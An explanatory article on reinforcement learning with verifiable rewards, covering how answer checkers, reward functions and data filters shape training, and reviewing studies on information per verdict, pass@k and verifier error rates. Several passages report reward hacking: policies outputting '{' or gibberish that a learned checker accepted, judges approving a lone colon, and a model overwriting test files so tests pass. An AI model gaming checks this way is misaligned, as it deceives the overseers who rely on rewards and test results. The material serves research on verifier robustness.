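# How verifiers, reward functions and data filters limit what AI models learn

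## How a check on the output changes a model's weights

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion weights, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The program uses its weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

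Training adjusts a model's weights to produce better text, but nothing in the weights defines "better". That standard has to come from outside, such as from an answer key, a suite of software tests, a person or second model that grades essays, or a program that removes junk pages from a collection of web text. Any such outside information is a grounding signal. When the signal is wrong, training moves the weights towards the wrong result as strongly as it would towards the right one.

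### Where the signal enters

In pretraining, the first stage, the training program takes a passage, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for a token given probability 0.01. The program then uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained this way on 14.8 trillion tokens. Nothing in this process checks whether a passage is true or a proof in it is valid. The program treats the passage as the right answer by definition, so the judging happened earlier, in the filter that let the passage into the training set.

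In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at DeepSeek showed how much the choice of training text can matter. They took a model with 1.3 billion weights that solved 2.9% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and trained it on 150 billion more tokens. The score rose to 20.5% when the tokens came from their own collection of mathematical text, but stayed at about 3% when the tokens came from collections of mostly scientific papers. The researchers advised caution about this result because they had not tried larger models or mixed the papers with other text.

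Supervised fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to pairs of a prompt and a response worth imitating. The signal is that someone or something accepted the response. A human expert may have written it, or the model may have generated many attempts, a few of which were accepted by a verifier (the program, model or person that decides whether a response is acceptable). The second method is called rejection sampling, and DeepSeek used it midway through building its reasoning model R1. Similarly, Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and start-ups for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, report that labs take successful attempts from reinforcement learning and train on them as examples.

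In reinforcement learning, the model (called the policy) writes its own attempts (called rollouts) instead of copying supplied responses. A reward function gives each rollout a numerical score, and training then makes the high-scoring rollouts more likely.

*DeepSeekMath* puts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning into one formula. For every token in a response, the change to the weights is proportional to

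coefficient × ∇ log π(token | prompt and preceding tokens)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the token, and ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights must move to raise it. Supervised fine-tuning sets the coefficient to 1 for every example. Rejection sampling uses 1 for attempts that pass and leaves out the rest, which amounts to 0. Reinforcement learning allows other values, including negative ones, so the weights can also move away from a bad attempt. Pretraining fits the scheme too, with 1 for text that the filter keeps and 0 for text that it drops.

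### One step on a maths problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check produces the reward. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* illustrates this with the problem of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The answer key contains only the final answer, 77.

The policy first attempts the problem several times, perhaps eight. The attempts differ because it draws tokens at random. Each should put its final answer in a marked box, and a short piece of code extracts the contents, ignoring the working above it. Suppose that two attempts reach the correct answer, 77, and six reach wrong ones. For example, one counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, and another forgets 2 and gets 75. The verifier compares each extracted answer with the key and accepts or rejects it. The reward function then assigns 1 to each accepted answer and 0 to each rejected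 one.

Eight rewards now have to become eight coefficients. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, gets them by comparing the attempts with one another. The coefficient for attempt *i* is its advantage:

A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Two successes in eight give a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Other counts give other values:

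| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success counts for more than a common one. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the rewards don't change the weights. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This happens often on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 85% of groups, and it learns nothing from the computing used on those groups.

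The update then multiplies every token's contribution by the advantage of the whole attempt, whether the token belongs to a decisive line or a clumsy one, because a check on the final answer doesn't show which lines were responsible for the result. GRPO limits the size of the change in two ways. It compares the new probability of an attempt with the old one and gives no credit for changes beyond a set ratio, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy. The updated policy then samples new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

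DeepSeek ran this cycle on DeepSeek-V3-Base to produce R1-Zero. Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 updates, for about 5.3 million graded attempts in total. Rules graded every attempt by matching answers for maths and running test cases for code, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run used no human-written solutions, but *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible candidates for the check to select from.

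### Verdicts that miss the intention

The reward in the formula is the number that the verifier outputs, which can differ from what the designer meant to reward, usually a correct answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) define two kinds of verifier error. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of all wrong responses that are accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of all correct responses that are rejected.

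What counts as an error depends on what the designer wants. An attempt at the primes problem might list 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19, which wrongly includes 9 and leaves out 2 and 7 but still adds up to 77. Accepting it is correct if the designer wants right answers, but a false positive if the designer wants sound reasoning. The mistake can't be detected from the boxed answer alone.

Wrongly accepting or rejecting one attempt changes the coefficients of the whole group. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the six failures in the earlier group of eight, that attempt's coefficient rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and the coefficients of the two correct attempts fall by a quarter, also to +1.29. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two correct attempts, that attempt's coefficient becomes −0.38, and training makes a correct solution less likely. The long-run effect of these errors depends largely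 on whether the policy can learn to produce outputs that trigger them.

Gupta and Joshi find four points at which errors get into the loop:

1. The reference can be wrong or incomplete. In HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, 11% of the reference solutions have this problem.
2. Extraction can miss the answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a published recipe for training open models, searched for answers to competition problems in three formats instead of one. Reported scores sometimes rose by up to 10 points, with no change to the model.
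3. The checker itself can fail. A string comparison rejects "0.5" where the key has "1/2", a test suite never tries the input on which a program breaks, and some language models acting as judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon.
4. The policy may have access to the checker. A model that can edit files can overwrite the code that runs the tests, and the tests then pass whatever the program does.

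Better answer keys do nothing about the fourth problem, and locking the test files does nothing about the first.

### Where RLVR came from

Rewarding an attempt because its answer passes a check is an older idea than the name. Lambert traces it through STaR, a line of work from 2022 onwards that trained models on reasoning with correct final answers, and through experiments that used the results of running code as feedback. In the usual reinforcement learning for chat models, people instead compared responses, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward.

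Lambert and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, replaced that second model with a function that pays a fixed reward for a correct response and nothing otherwise. They called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They had first planned to say "ground truth" rewards, but Lambert recalls that "verifiable" fitted better because a test can check a program even when many different programs would be right. Their training set had about 30,000 prompts, consisting of instructions with constraints that code can check and two collections of maths problems. They used PPO, an older algorithm that needs an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO later became popular partly because it uses the group's mean reward as that estimate, so it doesn't need the additional network.

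The first gains from RLVR were modest. It raised the GSM8K score of the 8-billion-weight version of Tülu 3 from 84.3% to 87.6%, but left the 70-billion-weight version at 93.5%, where there was little room to improve. OpenAI's o1, which appeared in preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, showed what the method could do with far more training. Open replications followed within weeks, and most of those listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO with a reward for accuracy. In August 2026, *Beyond the Best Guess* described RLVR as the standard way to train a model after pretraining. The range of tasks has also grown. Barber and Denain describe training on software repositories, spreadsheets and imitation websites, each task with its own grader.

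### Signals and computing power

*DeepSeek-R1* names three things that bring out reasoning in a pretrained model: hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. DeepSeek sometimes lacked a suitable verifier. Helpfulness in ordinary conversation has no answer key, so the team trained a model to predict preferences and used its scores as a reward. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer training on it risked reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward without doing what the designer intended. In software engineering, evaluations took so long that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning there, and R1 improved only slightly on its predecessor. Both limits date from January 2025, and neither proves that a better signal was unattainable. Barber and Denain argue more generally that a lab that adds computing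 power to reinforcement learning without varied, high-quality tasks risks wasting much of it.

The broader claim behind these cases is that the quality of grounding signals, as well as computing power, limits what models can do. The title of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states the opposing view. The study uses one verifier to supply rewards during training and a more trusted one to grade the finished policy, so it can test whether closer agreement between the two goes with a better policy. If the broader claim is right, two runs with equal computing power but verifiers of different quality should end at different levels of skill, and more computing power should not close the gap. If the verifier's errors instead average out over millions of attempts, a rough verifier with more computing power will be enough.

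## How much a reward can add to a model

The few million verdicts R1-Zero received on its answers during training contained very little information compared with its pretraining text, yet they raised its maths scores sharply. Researchers disagree about how so few verdicts had such a large effect, and about whether they taught the model new skills or only made it use skills it already had.

### The information in a verdict

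Information theory measures information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit when both answers are equally likely. An outcome with probability *p* conveys −log₂(*p*) bits, so less likely outcomes convey more information than more likely ones.

In pretraining, the outcome is the next token of the text. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 conveys 1 bit, and a token to which it gave 0.01 conveys 6.6 bits. (This is the pretraining loss in another unit, since a loss of 0.69 equals 1 bit.) In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail check, the outcome is the verdict. If the policy passes a share *p* of its attempts at a task, a pass conveys −log₂(*p*) bits and a fail conveys −log₂(1 − *p*). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

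H(*p*) = −*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A pass/fail verdict gives at most 1 bit of information on average, which happens when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 2%, a pass gives 5.6 bits but happens only once in 50 attempts, and a fail gives only 0.03 bits because it was almost certain, so the average is about 0.14 bits. The table compares the information in a verdict with the information in seeing the right answer.

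| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a verdict | Groups of 64 attempts with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 | almost none |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | almost none |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 5.6 | 0.14 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 | 94% |
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 | 99.9% |

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. For a task with a 2% pass rate, increasing the group size from 8 attempts to 64 cuts the share of such groups from 85% to 27%. At a 0.1% pass rate, even 64 attempts usually all fail.

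A model has to make most of its progress while its pass rate is low. Suppose that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes roughly the same computing power. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 then takes four equal stages, and a verdict conveys less than half a bit throughout. Next-token training is most informative over the same range. This is one reason to pretrain a model first and begin reinforcement learning only when it sometimes succeeds.

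Even these figures are upper limits. If five attempts at the primes problem all answer 78, rejecting one shows that all five are wrong, and the other four rejections add no information. When a problem has a single right answer, a group of 64 attempts can give the policy at most log₂(65), or about 6, bits of information about that answer.

### Bits per token

The length of the attempts widens the gap further. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates by how much in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can guess a good deal from the context, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he compares GPT-4's estimated trillion weights with its estimated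 ten trillion training tokens, which leaves room to store about 3 bits per token.

In reinforcement learning, a model must finish a whole attempt before it is graded. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, so it received less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person over an hour, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, which would provide less than 1 bit per million. He concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks offers about a millionth as much information per unit of computing power as pretraining does.

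Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. He also notes that a reward with partial credit could convey more than one bit. Bits differ in value too, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly ever does. He accepts that his argument may therefore be much weaker than it first appears. He guesses that the shortage of information reduces breadth, with reinforcement learning producing deep skill on the trained tasks and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere.

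In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tests one model's score rose while the other's fell. That fits Ord's guess. But the researchers also fine-tuned both models on 40,000 worked maths solutions, which supply far more bits per token, and this generally did more damage outside maths. Gemma got worse on every kind of non-maths test. If a richer signal from the same subject narrows a model more, a shortage of bits can't fully explain narrow gains.

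### How small an update can be

If verdicts convey few bits, a small change to the weights should be enough to store them. Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this in *LoRA Without Regret* using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix, adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices, and trains only those two. At rank 1, the thinnest setting, Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable numbers, compared with 8 billion weights in the full model.

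The company used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which it estimated provide at most 320,000 bits. Counting repeated answers only once lowers the limit to about 5 bits per problem, or 50,000 in all. Rank-1 LoRA training reached the same peak score as training every weight, within experimental noise. But in supervised fine-tuning on larger datasets, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly. *Tina*, a family of 1.5-billion-weight models, also used LoRA for reinforcement learning and matched or beat some models built on the same base with every weight trained.

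Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method trains a few numbers that scale fixed random matrices and reuses them across the model's layers, so 13 numbers can adjust billions of weights. Reinforcement learning with 13 trained numbers raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with as many numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

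Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each take up 208 bits. They hold everything that training added to the model, since the random matrices contain nothing about arithmetic. That seems too little space for a new method of solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

The headline figures may overstate the effect. Another table in the paper, with a baseline taken from earlier work, puts the model at 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, which leaves little for the 13 numbers to add. Across six maths tests, training 13 numbers recovered about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 recovered 87%. For a related model specialised in maths, though, training 196 numbers recovered only 29%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as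 Qwen models to reach the same score, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All of these experiments used maths, so they don't show how much a model must store to learn, say, a long software task.

### Why few bits can be enough

Counting bits doesn't account for how useful each one is. Most of the bits in a web page encode details such as which synonym the writer chose or whose name came next, and learning them makes a model only slightly better at any particular task. A reward's bits are all about whether the attempt succeeded, so a few of them may improve the policy more than many bits about other things.

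Morris and colleagues describe how training with rewards separates the useful features of an attempt from the accidental ones. Eight attempts at a problem differ in many ways, and most of the differences are accidents of wording. Features that help an attempt succeed correlate with high rewards, so their effects add up over thousands of attempts, while the effects of accidental features, which don't correlate with reward, cancel out. A worked solution has no rewards to distinguish the two, so a model that learns from it has to copy the phrasing along with the reasoning.

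On this account, reinforcement learning should produce fast gains on the rewarded task, do little for other tasks, and fail where the policy almost never succeeds. The gap between 91% and 83% with 13 trained numbers is consistent with this. But it isn't a clean test, because the supervised runs copied solutions that the model hadn't written. The paper notes that training on the model's own outputs might give different results.

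Rejection sampling gets its information from the same verifier verdicts as reinforcement learning, and it discards the failed attempts. It trains on every token of the model's successful attempts, but the model wrote those tokens itself, so they add no information about the task except that a verifier accepted them. A simple count of bits per token would therefore be wrong here. It would predict that rejection sampling beats reinforcement learning by a wide margin, which in general it doesn't. For a problem that the policy solves once in a thousand attempts, a worked solution from a person or a stronger model can convey about 10 bits that the policy would otherwise have had to find by trial and error.

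The two arguments are therefore compatible. A capable model can improve sharply within a few hundred updates because the bits it receives are relevant. But the number of bits limits what a reward can teach from scratch, and no realistic supply of verdicts could teach an untrained model English. The argument about relevance also depends on the verifier checking the real goal.

### New skills or better selection

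If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, the base model should solve the same problems as the trained model when given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a single problem with pass rate *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A problem the model solves on 2% of attempts has a pass@256 of 99.4%.

The average success rate and pass@k can move in opposite directions. If a base model solves each of two test problems 2% of the time, its average success rate (pass@1) is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. If training raises one problem to 90% and drops the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

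Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Qwen and Llama models, with and without RLVR, on maths, code and problems with images. The trained versions scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

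Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. The pattern also held for code, where a guess rarely passes a full set of tests. There is less evidence for their claim that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model, because they measured how likely the base model was to produce such reasoning on only two AIME problems.

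In the same experiments, six reinforcement learning algorithms each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A policy could close much of that gap through selection alone, without learning to solve any new problems.

Liu and colleagues gave a different answer in *ProRL* (2025). According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one training chip), and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would change their result.

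Training length can't be the only difference, because Cheng and colleagues saw both outcomes after 200 steps. Usually pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, maths training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a programming test.

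They also compared the strategies the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts. On one programming question, all 16 base attempts compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's attempts used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the search range.

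This doesn't prove that training created those strategies. If the base model used a strategy in 2% of its attempts, a sample of 16 would miss it 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of training, that changing the frequency of existing strategies can push pass@k in either direction. Problems with a success rate near 1 in *k* matter most. If training raises a problem's pass rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its pass@1024 rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. The model can then seem to have gained a solution that it already produced on rare attempts.

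Whether a solution is "beyond the base model" depends on how many attempts the model gets, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a solution. If training raises the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, someone who asks a question once gets a new ability, wherever it came from. The origin still matters to the developer, because the next round of training can reward only what the policy sometimes produces. The evidence so far suggests that in maths, training mainly makes the model more likely to give solutions it could already produce, though it has extended what models can solve on some tasks where the base model rarely succeeded.

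Mid-training, which is further next-token training on chosen data between general pretraining and reinforcement learning, can teach a model things that a verifier's verdicts cannot. At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, only 0.6% of groups of 64 attempts contain a success. If mid-training on similar material raises the pass rate to 2%, that share becomes 73%. Differences between base models suggest that this preparation matters. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its main maths experiments because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves maths, which made it harder to tell what reinforcement learning had added. In a related test by Yue and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts (*k*) they tried, but their models trained with reinforcement learning did not.

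### Compute curves and their ceilings

More computing power buys more attempts and more verdicts, but the returns shrink. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how. They fitted the pass rate *R* after an amount of computing *C* with an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘᵢ𝒹 / *C*)ᴮ)

Here *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches. *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the amount of compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. An invented run with a start of 30%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and *B* = 2 would reach 45% after 2,000 hours, 54% after 4,000, 58.2% after 8,000 and 59.5% after 16,000. A higher *B* or a lower *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 would bring it close to 60% sooner, but only a higher *A* would take it past 60%.

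The experiments trained an 8-billion-weight model on maths problems and measured it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000. The design choices had different effects:

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | much higher | passed the small model's results with a sixth of the computing |
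| Maximum response length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | higher | slower at first |
| More problems per update | higher | slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | from 0.52 to 0.61 when tested alone | little change |
| Newer loss function (CISPO instead of DAPO) | much higher when tested alone | faster |
| Generating attempts continuously while the weights update | similar | much faster |
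| Different scaling of the advantages | similar | little change |
| More attempts per problem, with the total fixed | similar | little change |

A model's performance can plateau for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as rounding differences between chips. One set of chips generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and rounding makes the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Correcting the mismatch with more precise arithmetic raised the plateau by 9 points with the same problems and answer key, while repeated runs varied by only 2 points either way.

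Some of these effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling. In that setting, the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, though it still helped a larger one. The effects of model size and response length are easier to interpret, because increasing either makes the policy better able to find a correct solution.

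It is also uncertain whether a given run has a visible ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs. One was the S-shaped curve, and the other had no ceiling, with each doubling of computing adding the same amount. The two were almost indistinguishable over that range. When the team continued to step 350, the run on maths alone followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while the run on maths and code flattened out. A run may therefore be too short to show where its limit lies. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for maths.

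Neither team varied the quality of the verifier. Khatri and colleagues leave richer rewards and more compute-intensive model-based verifiers to future work. Their curves therefore show how much a model can improve under different recipes with a fixed verifier, but not how much a better verifier would raise *A*.

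## Checking answers and formal proofs

Researchers have to change the verifier and keep the policy, problems and training recipe the same to learn what a better verifier adds. Mathematics is the easiest subject for this, and it has two kinds of automatic verifier. An answer checker compares the final answer in a response with an answer key, without checking the working. A proof checker verifies every step of an argument, but the argument has to be written in a formal language.

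### From a response to a verdict

An answer checker extracts the final answer, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form) and tests whether it matches the answer key. Suppose the key to a probability problem is "1/2" and a response ends with "0.5". Normalising removes spaces, dollar signs and typesetting commands, but it does no arithmetic. A checker that compares the characters therefore rejects the response, unless a programmer has added a rule for this case. A checker that compares numerical values accepts it, because both equal 0.5.

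Comparing numbers doesn't help when the answer is a formula. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about the diagonals of a polygon with *n* sides. The answer key has the binomial coefficient C(*n*, 4), and a model gave the equivalent *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24. A computer algebra program can show that the two are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the difference to zero, though such programs are slower and sometimes crash. In another of the paper's examples, the key has π/4 and the model answered 45°. These are equal only because the question asks for an angle, and many checkers don't use the question.

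Checkers in real training runs apply several tests in sequence, starting with the one that needs the least compute. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that extracts the answer after the reasoning and parses it with Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. If the resulting string matches the answer key, the checker accepts the answer. Otherwise it runs Math-Verify's fuller equivalence test, which can still make mistakes on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

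Judging whether a verdict is right sometimes requires a convention. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) told their annotators to reject a multiple-choice response that gives the correct letter next to the wrong text. They counted "12000" and "12,000" as equal but required names and dates to match exactly.

### How often answer checkers fail

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without using a model at all. The audit started from 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Every rewrite is correct by construction, so every rejection is a false negative and nobody has to adjudicate. Four configurations of common checkers produced these results:

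| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | whitespace and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade of string, number and algebra tests | 87.3% | crashes on fractions not in lowest terms (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading typeset formulas | 79.9% | whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

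The crudest method performed best. Most failures did not involve difficult mathematics, and a programmer could fix many of them in an afternoon. However, the string normaliser rejected 25% of rewrites between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on half of all pairs, so one library can give the same model quite different rewards depending on its settings.

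These percentages are not error rates in training, because Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it claims to support, and because a policy triggers the most common failure only if it puts a full stop in its answer box. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade overtakes the string normaliser.

The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when the correct answer was smaller. AIME answers are at most 999, so a test on AIME problems would never reveal this fault.

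The same tolerance is too strict for another problem, so no single tolerance suits both. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a problem about two workers who would need 12 and 14 days to do a job alone. Together they need exactly 84/13 days, but the answer key has the rounded value 6.46. The two values differ by 2.4 parts in 10,000, so the cascade's rule would reject the exact answer.

To measure error rates, Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 model-written responses to problems from four maths training sets and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each one against the answer key. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The team then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses from a strong reasoning model and computed precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) and recall (the share of correct responses that the checker accepts).

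The rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on every maths set. Their average recall was between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the checker, so they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On a set of general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, because the answers vary more in form and rules often fail to match equivalent ones such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers tend to be more complicated. A checker that works well for one generation of models can therefore work less well for the next.

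### Training with a second checker

If rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones, one remedy is to recheck the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker that uses a language model to compare each rejected answer with the answer key. Their first version used an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights.

At the rates measured on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems, the rules would accept about 470 of 1,000 attempts if half were correct. The 530 rejected attempts would include 30 correct ones. On these rejected attempts, the small model has a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.70, so it would accept about 15 correct answers and about 6 wrong ones. Overall recall would rise from 94% to 97%, but roughly 1% of wrong answers would be rewarded.

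The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different second checkers. The first two columns give the average score on six maths tests, and the third gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Second checker | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (maths) | Trained on general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| None, rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
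| Off-the-shelf 1.5B model | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| general-verifier, trained by another team | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| The team's own fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The off-the-shelf checker added 2.3 points on DeepScaleR and made training take about a quarter longer. The gap did not close with longer training, as expected if more computing power can't fully make up for missing verdicts. The evidence is thin because it comes from a 7-billion-parameter policy and the best checkpoint of each run. Still, the gain was larger in general science, where the rules miss over half of the correct answers.

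Fine-tuning on labelled examples improved the checker in the last row of the table, raising its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on answers that the rules rejected. But the checker failed when used as a reward. After about 450 updates on DeepScaleR, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same responses got worse. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted as an answer. In general science, the trained policy scored below the model it started from.

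A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of responses does little to predict how it will perform once a policy starts searching for its mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested a range of checkers with deliberately meaningless answers. Their fine-tuned checker accepted 29.5% of near-empty answers. The off-the-shelf checker accepted 23.6%, even though no hacking had appeared in the training run that used it. The team suspects that the policy was too weak to find the flaw, in which case a stronger one might.

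xVerify, the checker that Chen and colleagues trained, held up much better. It outputs only a verdict, without writing out any reasoning first, and the 3-billion-weight version accepted 0.2% of the near-empty answers. It is also an accurate classifier. On maths questions in Chen and colleagues' own test, the smallest xVerify model was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for Math-Verify. (The overall figures, 96.9% and 65.9%, exaggerate the difference, because Math-Verify was never meant for multiple choice or for sorting text into categories.)

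When Huang and colleagues used xVerify as the second checker on DeepScaleR, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts. The policy scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% with the off-the-shelf model and 15.3% with rules alone. xVerify had recovered 65% of the correct answers that the rules rejected, while the off-the-shelf model had recovered 50%. Although xVerify was clearly the better classifier, the 1.3-point gain over the off-the-shelf model could be noise, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Resistance to hacking may be the better reason to choose xVerify.

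### How much a second look is worth

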